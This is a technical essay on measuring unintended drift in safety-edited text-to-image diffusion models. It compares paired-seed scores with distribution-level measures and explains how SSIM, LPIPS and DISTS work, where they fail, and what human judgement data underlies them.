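Both comparisons with the original model give the same order, and FID against photographs reverses it. An FID against the original model might therefore also have distinguished EraseDiff from OVW. This is weak evidence because it covers only three methods, but it suggests that much of the benefit can come from using the right reference, even without pairing.

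### The argument for pairing

The case for a paired score as a measure of drift rests on four premises:

- On retain prompts, the edited model should do what the original did.
- With a shared seed, an unchanged model draws the same picture, and a slightly changed model draws a similar one.
- The distance grows with the differences that matter to people.
- The test prompts represent those the edit should not affect.

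A retain set is, almost by definition, the set of inputs on which the edited model should do what the original did. Schioppa and colleagues use the word "integrity" to make this aim explicit, because "retention" in unlearning research usually means keeping a test score at its old level, and a model's behaviour can change even when its score doesn't.

The premise that a shared seed makes the two models' images comparable has good support for mild edits. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that different models tend to turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, and that this tendency extends to fine-tuned models and to conditional models, which generate images to match an input such as a prompt. The premise becomes doubtful when the edit is strong enough to change the composition, which forms in the first few steps of generation.

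Schioppa and colleagues rely on the research that introduced LPIPS for evidence on whether its distance matches what people notice.

Researchers choose their own test prompts, and recently they have done so more carefully. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests 100 erased concepts, 100 retained ones and 1,000 COCO captions, and computes FID and LPIPS against the unedited model's pictures for each group. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests concepts adjacent to the erased one. It reports LPIPS and classifier accuracy, which averaged 77.8% on the adjacent concepts for its own method and 75.3% for an older one. Reporting both is useful because a picture can change a great deal and still show the right object.

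### What a paired score implies about the distribution

A paired score compares individual pictures, but many users care only about the distribution. There is a simple mathematical relation between the two.

For a given prompt c, let P be the distribution of the original model's pictures and Q that of the edited model's. A coupling is any rule for drawing one picture from P and one from Q together, such that each picture on its own still follows its own distribution. Every coupling has an average distance between the two pictures it draws. The smallest average that any coupling can achieve is the optimal transport cost,

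W(P, Q) = min E [ d(x, y) ], taken over all couplings of x from P and y from Q

One can think of it as the least total effort needed to turn one collection of pictures into the other, if changing picture x into picture y takes d(x, y) effort. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Choosing a seed at random and giving it to both models is one such coupling, because each model on its own still receives a random seed. The smallest average over all couplings cannot exceed the average for this one, so

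W(P, Q) ≤ E [ d( G(c, g), G′(c, g) ) ], averaged over seeds g

The same holds after averaging over prompts, and the integrity metric then appears on the right-hand side. The proof assumes only that d is never negative, so it works for LPIPS, pixel distances and any other distance.

A low paired score therefore rules out a large change in the distribution, but how large depends on the property of interest. Suppose any two pictures that a weapon detector classifies differently are at least 0.4 apart in LPIPS. If the average distance over all pairs is 0.08, the detector can classify the two pictures differently in at most 0.08/0.4 = 20% of pairs, so the share of pictures with weapons cannot have changed by more than 20 percentage points. That is a fairly weak guarantee for a score as low as OVW's. If the weapon is a small knife that changes LPIPS by only 0.05, the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't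 limit the change at all.

Averaging paired distances dilutes damage to a rare subject, just as averaging CLIPScores does. But the researcher still has a distance for every prompt and can sort the prompts from largest distance to smallest, which would put a few ruined images of cameras at the top. Pooled FID doesn't allow this because it gives a single score for the whole set of images.

A high paired score proves much less, because the shared seed may be a poor coupling. For example, an edit could multiply the starting noise by −1 and leave the original model otherwise unchanged, with a sampler that adds no further randomness. Every Gaussian noise pattern is exactly as likely as its negative, so for every prompt the edited model produces the same pictures as before, equally often, and the optimal transport cost is zero. But each seed now produces a picture that a different seed used to produce,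 so the paired score can be very high.

An edit that only changes which seed gives which picture can score worse than a harmful one. Suppose that for "a frog" the original model draws a green frog for half the seeds and a brown one for the other half. Suppose also that reversing the noise switches the colour, and that the two pictures are 0.5 apart. An edit that reverses the noise changes every picture, so its paired score is 0.5, although the model still draws both colours equally often. An edit that makes the model draw only green frogs removes half the variety, but it changes only the seeds that used to give brown ones, so its paired score is 0.25, which is also the optimal transport cost.

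If the two models' pictures for a given seed are unrelated but the distribution is unchanged, the paired score equals the average distance between two of the original model's own pictures for the same prompt and different seeds. This baseline is useful to have beside any paired score, because the closer the score is to it, the less information the score contains about whether the distribution has changed.

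In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, the paired distance on COCO captions rose from 0.05 to 0.30 as the number of erased artists increased from 1 to 100. Over the same range, FID rose only from 14.37 to 15.09 (the original model scored 14.49), and the CLIP score fell only from 31.35 to 30.08. The paper interprets this as a harmless change in which image each seed produces. With 500 artists erased, FID jumped to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell to 21.06, which means the model was badly damaged, but the paired distance rose only to 0.44. The paired distance registered small changes early but didn't distinguish sharply between a different image and a ruined one.

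By the inequality, the paired score is only an upper limit on how far the edited model's distribution differs from the original's, but some papers treat it as a measure of that difference. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) do so in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, using LPIPS between the two models' pictures from identical noise. When their graphs show one edit preserving less of the original than another, the edit may have damaged more, or it may just have reassigned more seeds to different pictures.

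Using paired distance to show that erasure worked has the same problem. *TEA* (2026) counts a large LPIPS distance on prompts that name the erased artist as a success, and a small one on prompts that name other artists. Reversing the noise would produce a large distance on the erased artist's prompts even if nothing had been erased. *TEA* also reports the difference between the two distances, which partly guards against this because reshuffling would normally affect all artists alike. A classifier like the one Schioppa and colleagues used is still the safer test of erasure.

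### Whether the original's picture is the right reference

The reshuffled seeds raise a more basic objection, which researchers on fast video generation have developed most fully. Their methods skip part of the computation, and they commonly judge the result by comparing it with the full computation's output for the same seed. Chu and Patel (2026), in *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps*, argue that this comparison is often the wrong one. The original's output for a given seed is just one draw from everything the model could have produced, with "no intrinsic claim to being 'correct.'" Users supply only a prompt, and they want a good video that matches it, whether or not it also matches the one the full computation would have produced.

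Chu and Patel also explain when the comparison fails. The first sampling steps fix the overall composition, the layout of the subject and the rough colours. If a method leaves those steps nearly intact, the remaining differences are small, and the paired distance is a reasonable guide to quality. If it disturbs them enough, the model produces a different composition, which may be just as good. Two good videos of the same prompt can then be far apart, so in their view the paired score is no longer a reasonable guide to quality. They expect pixel-based scores to become unreliable first, then structural similarity, and LPIPS last.

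They compared versions of a video model that used fewer steps with the full 40-step version. They measured each version's LPIPS distance from the full version and scored all of them on VBench, a benchmark that covers sixteen aspects of video quality and agreement with the prompt. The 40-step version scored 83.1% on VBench. With 30 steps the score barely fell, to 82.9%, yet the LPIPS distance was 0.60. With 20 steps the score fell to 81.6%, but the distance was smaller, at 0.44. With 10 steps the score fell to 75.7%, and the distance was 0.65, only slightly more than with 30 steps. Anyone who judged quality by LPIPS alone would have preferred 20 steps to 30.

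Quantization researchers tend to take the opposite view. Lewandowski and colleagues use the full-precision model's output as the reference because it gives "a direct and sensitive measure" of the damage from quantization. They compared three fast settings of Sana with the normal 20-step model on 1,024 COCO captions. The table includes Image Reward, a score from a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

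| Setting | Paired LPIPS | FID against photographs | Image Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps at 4 bits, 5 at full precision | 0.20 | 71.2 | 1.043 |
| 25 steps at 4 bits | 0.31 | 71.8 | 1.041 |
| 8 steps at full precision | 0.41 | 71.5 | 0.948 |

LPIPS separates the three settings clearly, while FID barely does. *Cheap Memory Costs Future Compute* (2026) reports a similar result for video generation, comparing two ways of saving computation on 15 prompts with three seeds each. One method had better pixel agreement with the same-seed reference on all 15 prompts, but three measures of how a video changes over its own length did not distinguish the two methods.

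A sensitive measure is useful only if it responds to something that matters, and the Sana results are mixed on this. The 8-step setting also scores worse on Image Reward. The other two settings score almost the same, although LPIPS rises by half between them. That extra distance may only reflect different pictures of equal quality, as Chu and Patel would predict.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Quantization is supposed to carry out the same computation with fewer resources, so the original model's output is correct by definition. Chu and Patel want to know whether a video is good. A safety edit falls in between. On retain prompts the developer wants no change, as in quantization, and a model can change in important ways without losing quality. VBench scores would hardly change if an edited model began to draw every surgeon as a man. But the developer usually wants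 to preserve the distribution of outputs, and for that purpose Chu and Patel are right that no single seed's picture has a special status.

The transport inequality suggests a way to use the paired score that respects both points. If the score is low, the objection matters little, because the distribution cannot have moved far, whichever pictures the seeds give. If the score is high, the researcher should draw many seeds for each affected prompt and compare the two models' collections for that prompt. Chu and Patel follow a similar rule. They report paired scores to see whether a method has stayed near the reference, and judge quality with VBench.

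Even someone who cares only about distributions has a reason to reuse seeds. Suppose the aim is to estimate how much less often the edited model draws a recognisable camera. Let s be 1 if a classifier recognises the camera in the original's picture and 0 if not, and let s′ be the same for the edited model. The variance of the difference is

Var(s′ − s) = Var(s′) + Var(s) − 2 Cov(s′, s)

The covariance is zero with separate seeds, but positive with shared seeds whenever the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. A positive covariance makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves this result for simulations of an economy, where the seed fixes the random events that both of the compared policies face.

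Pairing can make the estimate considerably more precise. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured this gain for image classifiers by comparing their accuracy on the same photographs before and after various kinds of damage. For digital corruptions, pairing cut the variance to about a third of its unpaired value, which shortens the error bar by about 40%. For a more diverse set of changes, the variance fell only to 87% of its unpaired value. Under the most extreme damage, pairing made almost no difference, because the results before and after were only weakly correlated. A safety edit that made every seed produce an unrelated image would remove the benefit in the same way, but the estimate would still be correct.

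## How SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS compute a distance

The distance d in a paired score determines which changes count as drift. Most erasure studies that report a paired score use LPIPS, but Hong and colleagues used SSIM, which compares grey values in small windows. Like LPIPS, DISTS uses a neural network, but it compares averages over the whole picture, so it tolerates rearranged detail.

### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both pictures and compares what the window contains at each position. It usually works on grey values, from 0 for black to 255 for white. For each window it needs the mean grey values μ₁ and μ₂, the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the covariance σ₁₂, which is positive when pixels that are bright in one picture tend to be bright in the other. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*,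 give the three terms as

luminance: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. The usual choices are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ = C₂/2. The luminance term equals 1 when the two means agree, and the contrast term equals 1 when the standard deviations agree. The structure term is close to an ordinary correlation coefficient. SSIM is their product, which simplifies to

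SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

SSIM's standard window is 11 pixels wide and gives the central pixels the most weight. The score for a picture is the mean over all window positions. Identical pictures score 1, and the lowest possible score is just above −1.

A patch of four pixels, all with equal weight, is enough to see the formula at work. Suppose the original has the values 60 and 100 in its top row and again in its bottom row, while the edited picture has 80 and 100 in the top row and 80 and 140 in the bottom row. The means are 80 and 100, the variances 400 and 600, and the covariance 400. Then

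l = (2 × 80 × 100 + 6.5) / (80² + 100² + 6.5) ≈ 0.976

c = (2 × 20 × 24.5 + 58.5) / (400 + 600 + 58.5) ≈ 0.981

s = (400 + 29.3) / (20 × 24.5 + 29.3) ≈ 0.827

and the product is about 0.79. Most of the loss comes from the structure term, because the bottom right pixel brightened more than its neighbours. If the edit had made every pixel brighter by 20, the contrast and structure terms would both be 1 and the score would be 0.976. If it had swapped the two columns, the means and variances would be unchanged but the covariance would be −400, and the score would be −0.86.

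SSIM responds to relative changes in brightness, so it exaggerates differences in dark areas. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) compares a black picture with one at grey level 2, which most people could hardly tell apart. The formula gives 6.5 / (4 + 6.5) ≈ 0.62. The same two-level difference near white gives almost exactly 1. An edited model's night scenes could therefore get low SSIM scores even when nobody can see a change.

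### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They built it on the finding that the internal features of networks trained to classify photographs match human judgements of similarity better than SSIM does. The network that supplies the features is called the backbone and is usually AlexNet or VGG, two older image classifiers.

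Both pictures go through the backbone, and LPIPS records the activity at five layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that show how strongly the picture matches some pattern at each position. Early layers have fine grids and respond to things like edges and colours. Later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger shapes. With a for the original's activity at one position of one layer and b for the edited picture's,

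LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖ w ⊙ (a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖) ‖²

LPIPS compares the channel values that two pictures produce at each position in several layers of a neural network. It scales each picture's list of values to Euclidean length 1, subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight w, then squares the results and adds them up. It averages these sums over all positions in a layer and adds the layer averages to get the distance.

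Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1, and at one position the original picture's values are (3, 4) and the edited picture's are (4, 3). LPIPS divides each pair by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the edited picture's values were (6, 8), dividing by their length, 10, would give (0.6, 0.8), the same as the original, and the position would contribute zero. LPIPS thus compares the mix of patterns at each position and ignores their overall strength.

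The LPIPS weights are trained on people's choices about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Training keeps the weights from going negative, so a larger difference in a channel never reduces the distance. There are 1,152 weights for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. After training, 79.7% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer are zero, so most of that layer's channels don't affect the distance. In the last layer, only 27.7% are zero.

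AlexNet and VGG match human choices about equally often (69.8% and 69.2% of the time), but their distances can't be compared directly. During training, a small extra network turns a pair of distances into a predicted human choice. That network could adjust if every distance doubled, so nothing fixes the unit of LPIPS distance. A change that scores 0.2 with AlexNet may be more or less visible than one that scores 0.2 with VGG. A single conversion factor would not make the two comparable, because VGG matched human choices more often on simple distortions such as blur and noise, while AlexNet did so on the output of colourisation programs. Published LPIPS values usually lie between 0 and 1, but the formula does not cap them at 1.

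### DISTS

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) to treat pictures as similar when people see the same texture, even if nearly every pixel differs, as in two photographs of the same lawn. It uses five layers of VGG and adds the picture itself as an extra layer, so only identical pictures have a distance of zero.

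DISTS averages each channel over the whole image, which gives 1,475 means. To check whether these means capture what a texture looks like, Ding and colleagues adjusted random noise until its means matched those of a photographed texture. The result looked like the same texture in a different arrangement.

For each channel, DISTS then computes two similarities that closely resemble those in SSIM:

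texture: t = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)

structure: s = (2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

The means, variances and covariance here describe a whole channel, with no sliding window, and both constants are one millionth. The distance is

DISTS = 1 − Σ (α t + β s), summed over all channels

where α and β are positive weights for each channel and add up to 1 overall.

When a fresh sample of grass replaces the old one, the blades stand in different places. The covariances drop towards zero, which lowers the structure terms, but the means hardly change, so the texture terms stay near 1. The weights then determine whether the distance is small. Ding and colleagues trained them both to match human ratings of image quality and to give a small distance between two pieces cut from the same texture. The texture training presumably lowers the structure weight β for any channel in which the structure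 of two such pieces differs. They report that, for a reasonable tolerance of texture changes, the texture weights α must add up to more than the β weights.

They also rebuilt DISTS step by step from LPIPS to find out which changes mattered. Ten people had ranked altered versions of ten textures by similarity to the original. The squared differences of LPIPS gave a rank correlation of 0.41 with these human rankings. Comparing means and covariances in small windows raised it to 0.67, and comparing them over the whole picture raised it to 0.80. Adding the texture training raised it to 0.91. Whole-picture statistics therefore account for much of the improvement, but they also prevent DISTS from showing where in a picture the change occurred.

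### Five hard cases

An edited model's picture can differ from the original's in ways that these formulas treat very differently. In the table, "measured" means at least one paper discussed here tested the case, and "formula" means the result is predicted from the calculation alone.

| Change | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by a few pixels | large (measured) | small to moderate (measured) | small (measured) |
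| Resampled texture | large (measured) | large (measured) | small (measured) |
| Colour cast | almost none if grey values hold (measured) | can be too small (measured) | can be too small (measured) |
| Mirrored layout | large (measured on gradients only) | large (formula) | moderate (formula) |
| Changed face, same scene | small (formula) | small (formula) | small (formula) |

SSIM compares each pixel with the pixel in the same place, so even a slight shift misaligns fine detail. In the four-pixel patch, swapping the columns had the same effect as shifting narrow stripes by one pixel, and it lowered the score from 1 to −0.86. LPIPS also compares matching positions, but the grids in its later layers are so coarse that a small shift often stays within one cell. DISTS uses means over the whole picture, which a shift affects only at the borders.

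Ding and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of distorted photographs with human quality ratings. They shifted the originals sideways by 5% and checked how well each measure still predicted the ratings. The rank correlation fell from 0.948 to 0.171 for SSIM, from 0.932 to 0.811 for LPIPS, and only from 0.954 to 0.948 for DISTS. They did not collect new ratings but assumed that people would give the same ones after the shift, which seems safe for such a small change. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) found the same contrast between SSIM and LPIPS on slightly misaligned pictures.

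Small shifts also affect LPIPS, however. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), viewers chose which of two pictures was closer to a reference. A one-pixel shift changed none of their choices, but it did change which picture was closer according to LPIPS and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several resolutions. One cause is that AlexNet and VGG shrink their grids by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values, which can jump when the picture moves slightly. DISTS replaces this step with a smoother average. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted patches of 64 by 64 pixels and scored how well each measure predicted which patches people would take for identical. A two-pixel shift lowered the score of MS-SSIM by about 18 points, and that of LPIPS with AlexNet by about 7 points without the learned weights and 3 with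 them.

Hong and colleagues reported an SSIM of 0.231 for the method of Gandikota and colleagues, but some of the lost similarity may have come from objects that had only moved slightly.

If an edit redraws the gravel on a path, the new stones will not line up with the old ones. Ding and colleagues compared a photograph of grass with a heavily compressed copy and with a fresh crop of the same grass. SSIM and LPIPS both scored the compressed copy as closer to the original. People preferred the fresh crop, and DISTS scored it as closer. Tolerating resampled texture in this way is a drawback only for users who need the exact picture again.

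SSIM usually compares greyscale versions of the two images, so it can miss a colour cast. Blue contributes only 11.4% of the grey value in the usual conversion. If an edit raises blue from 128 to 228 in a plain grey area where red, green and blue were all 128, the area turns visibly blue, but its grey value rises by only 11.4 and SSIM is still 0.996. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, which people generally take to mean that two pictures are indistinguishable.

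LPIPS and DISTS take the colour picture as input, so they respond to a cast, though perhaps not strongly enough. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, describe two altered versions of a photograph that have almost the same pixel error. People rated the quality of the JPEG-compressed version at 3.67 out of 5 and the colour-shifted version at 1.47, but LPIPS (with VGG) and DISTS both put the colour-shifted version closer to the original. Saini and colleagues chose this pair to demonstrate their own measure, so it shows that the error can happen but not that it is common. For another photograph, they found that a colour change had to be about 1.6 times as large as a blur, in pixel terms, to produce the same distance with either measure. Some leniency towards colour changes is right because people see fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness, but that reason doesn't apply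 to a cast over the whole picture.

**A mirrored layout.** If the edited model draws the same frog facing the other way, SSIM and LPIPS should both report a large change, because the two pictures have little in common position by position. The closest test is in *Understanding SSIM*, which compares a smooth gradient from dark to light with its mirror image. The structure term was −0.90 when the pictures were 16 pixels wide but +0.86 when they were 256 pixels wide. In the larger picture, the grey values change so little within a window that the constants dominate the formula. SSIM can therefore miss a reversal in areas of gradual shading, such as skies.

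DISTS should be less sensitive to mirroring, because mirroring moves patterns without removing them, although some activity will shift from a channel that responds to left-leaning edges to one that responds to right-leaning edges. If all the texture terms stayed at 1 and all the structure terms dropped to 0, the distance would equal the sum of the β weights, which is less than one half. Ding and colleagues tested small rotations and enlargements, but no mirror images.

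Suppose only one person's face changes in a street scene, and the face covers 2% of the picture. If SSIM is 0.3 within the face and 1 elsewhere, the average is 0.986. If the LPIPS distance is 0.5 within the face and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.01, far below 0.08, the lowest average drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured after erasing Van Gogh. The real LPIPS distance would be somewhat higher, because each position in a late layer covers a wide area of the image, so the change also affects neighbouring positions.

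DISTS can also barely register a change confined to the face. If a channel varies equally over the whole picture and only the face stops matching, its structure term falls from 1 to about 0.98. The term for a channel that responds almost only to faces would fall much further, but that channel is one of many. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) identifies comparison over the whole picture as a key difference between DISTS and the other two measures.

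None of these papers tested a changed face, but this case may matter more for safety edits than the other four. Erasing one celebrity could well alter other people's faces and leave their surroundings unchanged. Researchers can avoid missing such a change by cropping both pictures to the face before they compute a distance. A map of SSIM values can also show where the pictures differ, if the rest of the scene has not moved.

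### Settings that change the number

Resolution affects all three measures. SSIM's 11-pixel window covers about 4% of the width of a 256-pixel picture but only 1% of a 1,024-pixel one, so it compares finer detail in the larger picture. The standard advice for SSIM is to shrink pictures until the shorter side has 256 pixels, and Ding and colleagues did the same for DISTS. Zhang and colleagues trained LPIPS on patches of only 64 by 64 pixels. When Saini and colleagues rescored a standard set of distorted photographs at 512 pixels instead of 256, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.815 to 0.717 for DISTS and from 0.757 to 0.661 for LPIPS with VGG. Most image generators now produce pictures larger than 256 pixels, so a drift study should state the size it used for comparison.

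Venkataramanan and colleagues compared more than ten public versions of SSIM and found that only some shrink large pictures automatically. The versions also differ in window shape and in how they treat borders. On one set of photographs, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.755 for one version and 0.628 for another, although both are supposed to compute the same index.

SSIM's constants also depend on the range of pixel values. Many programs store pixels as values between 0 and 1, in which case C₁ should be 0.0001. If a researcher leaves it at 6.5, every edit will seem to change little, because even a completely black picture compared with a completely white one scores 6.5 / 7.5 ≈ 0.87.

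A higher LPIPS or DISTS score means more change, while a higher SSIM score means less. Subtracting SSIM from 1 turns it into a distance, but it still does not share a unit with the other two.

Adding up the LPIPS distances from successive edits can understate the total change, because LPIPS sums squared differences and so behaves like the square of an ordinary distance. Suppose a developer makes ten safety edits, each of which moves a picture by an LPIPS distance of 0.01. Each step is an ordinary distance of √0.01 = 0.1, and ten steps in the same direction add up to 1. The LPIPS distance from the original to the final picture can therefore reach 1² = 1, ten times the sum of the separate scores. The same holds for DISTS, since Ding and colleagues prove that its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Anyone tracking drift over a series of edits should compare each version with the first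 model as well as with its predecessor.

### Small changes that fool the measures

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead the network but are too small for people to notice. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested whether such changes could reverse which of two pictures a measure ranks as closer to a reference. They did so on many samples for LPIPS, DISTS and SSIM. SSIM contains no neural network, so the problem is not limited to learned features. LPIPS with AlexNet was the most vulnerable to an attack that alters a single pixel, which reversed its ranking for 82% of samples.

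Several groups have tried to make these measures more robust. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, describe E-LPIPS, which applies many random transformations to the pictures before comparing them, and R-LPIPS, which trains on adversarial examples. They also show that DreamSim, a newer measure that combines several networks, can assign two visually identical pictures the same distance as two pictures of different things. Their own measure uses a network whose output can never move further than its input, which gives the guarantee

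| d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y) | ≤ ‖δ‖

for any change δ to picture x, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This is less protection than it may seem. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, altering every value by one grey level gives ‖δ‖ ≈ 1.5, and the distance itself only runs from 0 to 2.

Ordinary safety edits are not designed to exploit weaknesses in LPIPS, so these attacks provide little evidence of how often the measure will be wrong by accident. The danger is greater if a developer trains the edited model to minimise the same distance later used to evaluate it. Ding and colleagues started from a noisy picture and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce its distance from a reference. Using LPIPS, they recovered most of the reference but left visible flaws. With two other measures that discard more information, the result looked badly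 wrong even though its distance had fallen substantially. The training loss of Schioppa and colleagues is safer in this respect because it never optimises LPIPS directly.

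## What human judgements stand behind the measures

LPIPS and DISTS get their weights from human judgements, and the case for SSIM rests on how well it predicts them. But the people who made these judgements answered different questions. Some said whether they could see a difference, some said which of two differences was larger, and some rated how bad a picture looked. A measure that predicts one of these judgements need not predict the others. If an edited model puts grass under a frog, a viewer may notice the grass at once, think it a small change and not mind it at all. If the model slightly alters the face in a portrait of the viewer's sister, the change is also small, but the viewer may mind it a great deal.

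### Four kinds of test

A same/different test is the most direct way to find out whether people notice a change. An observer sees two pictures, one after the other, and says whether they are the same. Each answer is right or wrong, so little depends on how the observer understands the question. By the usual convention, two pictures are one just noticeable difference (JND) apart if 75% of observers can see the difference. The test can't compare the sizes of much larger changes, because adding some grass to a picture of a frog and turning the frog into a car may both score 100%.

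To measure the size of a change, researchers mostly use the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), in which an observer sees a reference and two altered versions and picks the closer one. Observers don't have to learn a scale, but they can choose what to attend to. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and either answer is reasonable. A 2AFC test also only orders changes to the same reference, so it doesn't show whether an image of a frog changed more than an image of a church.

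Opinion scores put every picture on one scale. Observers rate each picture, for example from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017), people need careful training to use such a scale, and even then they use it differently from each other and from one day to the next. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collects only relative choices because people find it hard to give consistent similarity scores to pairs of images.

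Researchers can also turn pairwise choices into a scale. The standard model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, assumes that an observer's impression of picture i varies randomly around a true quality qᵢ, with the same spread for every picture. The probability that an observer prefers picture i to picture j is then

P = Φ( (qᵢ − qⱼ) / 1.4826 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the constant makes a gap of 1 correspond to a 75% preference. A gap of 2 corresponds to 91%. If 27 of 30 observers prefer one picture, the estimated gap is about 1.9. If all 30 do, the estimate is infinite, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk have to add an assumption about plausible gaps to keep it finite. The method therefore works best for pictures close enough in quality that people disagree about them.

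Many papers call the unit of this quality scale a just noticeable difference (JND), but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk think this is a mistake and call it a "just objectionable difference" instead. If one copy of a photograph is blurred and another has added noise, the two may look equally bad although anyone can tell them apart. They are then several JNDs apart but equal in quality. The distinction matters for safety edits because two equally good images of a frog can also be many JNDs apart.

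### The judgements behind LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues fitted LPIPS to their BAPPS dataset (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). They cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and made two damaged versions of each. Some of the damage came from ordinary operations such as blur, noise, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, and some came from 96 small neural networks trained briefly to reproduce the typical flaws of such networks. For a separate test, they used the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colourise pictures, or fill in missing video frames.

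Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked which of two versions was closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. Two people judged each training example and five judged each test example, which gave about 484,000 judgements. Zhang and colleagues included some comparisons with an obvious answer, and about 90% of the workers got at least 14 out of 15 of these right.

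Across the six test sets, people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three networks trained only to classify photographs matched between 67.0% and 68.9% of the human choices. SSIM matched 63.1%, no better than plain pixel error at 63.2%.

It is tempting to read 73.9% as the best score a measure could reach, but it is not. Zhang and colleagues give the formula p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of observers who chose one particular version. If four of five people choose the left patch, this gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the formula counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Of the ten possible pairs of different people, only six agree. If the 73.9% comes from the five recorded votes, as their description suggests, the chance that two different people agree is

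(5 × 0.739 − 1) / 4 ≈ 67%

So the networks matched a person's choice about as often as another person would have. A measure that always matched the majority would do better, scoring between 78% and 84% on these votes.

Ding and colleagues later scored their own DISTS and the finished VGG version of LPIPS on the same test sets. The column for people uses Zhang and colleagues' formula.

| Source of the altered patches | People | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
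|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortions | 80.8% | 60.5% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Small neural networks | 84.4% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| Enlargement | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Video deblurring | 67.1% | 58.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Colourisation | 68.8% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Missing video frames | 68.6% | 57.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

DISTS does as well as LPIPS here even though it never learned from these judgements. LPIPS leads SSIM by 15.5 points for ordinary distortions, where warps and shifts hurt SSIM, but by only 0.1 points for colourisation. Over all four kinds of real program, the lead averages 3.3 points. An image generator's output is probably more like the output of those programs than like a blurred or warped photograph, so the headline advantage of LPIPS may overstate its advantage in measuring drift.

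Because observers in a 2AFC test can decide for themselves what counts as close, Zhang and colleagues ran a same/different test as a check. Each observer saw two patches for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank. Three people judged each of 9,600 pairs. To score a measure, Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs by distance and checked whether the ones people had called "the same" came first. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses both tests in this form to compare vision networks.

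Across measures, the results of the two tests had a correlation of 0.928, so a network that predicted the 2AFC choices well usually predicted the same/different answers well too. This does not mean that the two kinds of judgement agree that closely for individual pictures. The same/different test also does not show how large an LPIPS distance must be before people notice a difference. With three votes per pair, the share of people who notice can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to locate a 75% threshold.

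The observers also made a fair number of mistakes. Each saw 160 real pairs and 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise added to one patch. They called 70.4% of the check pairs "the same", or about 28 of the 40. Even if they noticed the heavy noise every time, they must have called about 4 of the 32 identical pairs different, so their false-alarm rate was at least 12%. They called 72.1% of the real pairs different, and some of those answers were presumably false alarms too.

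### The ratings behind SSIM and DISTS

SSIM has no weights fitted to human judgements. The human evidence for it comes from databases of opinion scores that researchers use to test such measures. One influential database, LIVE, applies five types of distortion to 29 photographs. Its makers ran seven sessions, two each for two of the distortion types and one for each of the others, and the scales did not match across sessions.

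As Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe, they needed eight further experiments to align the scales.

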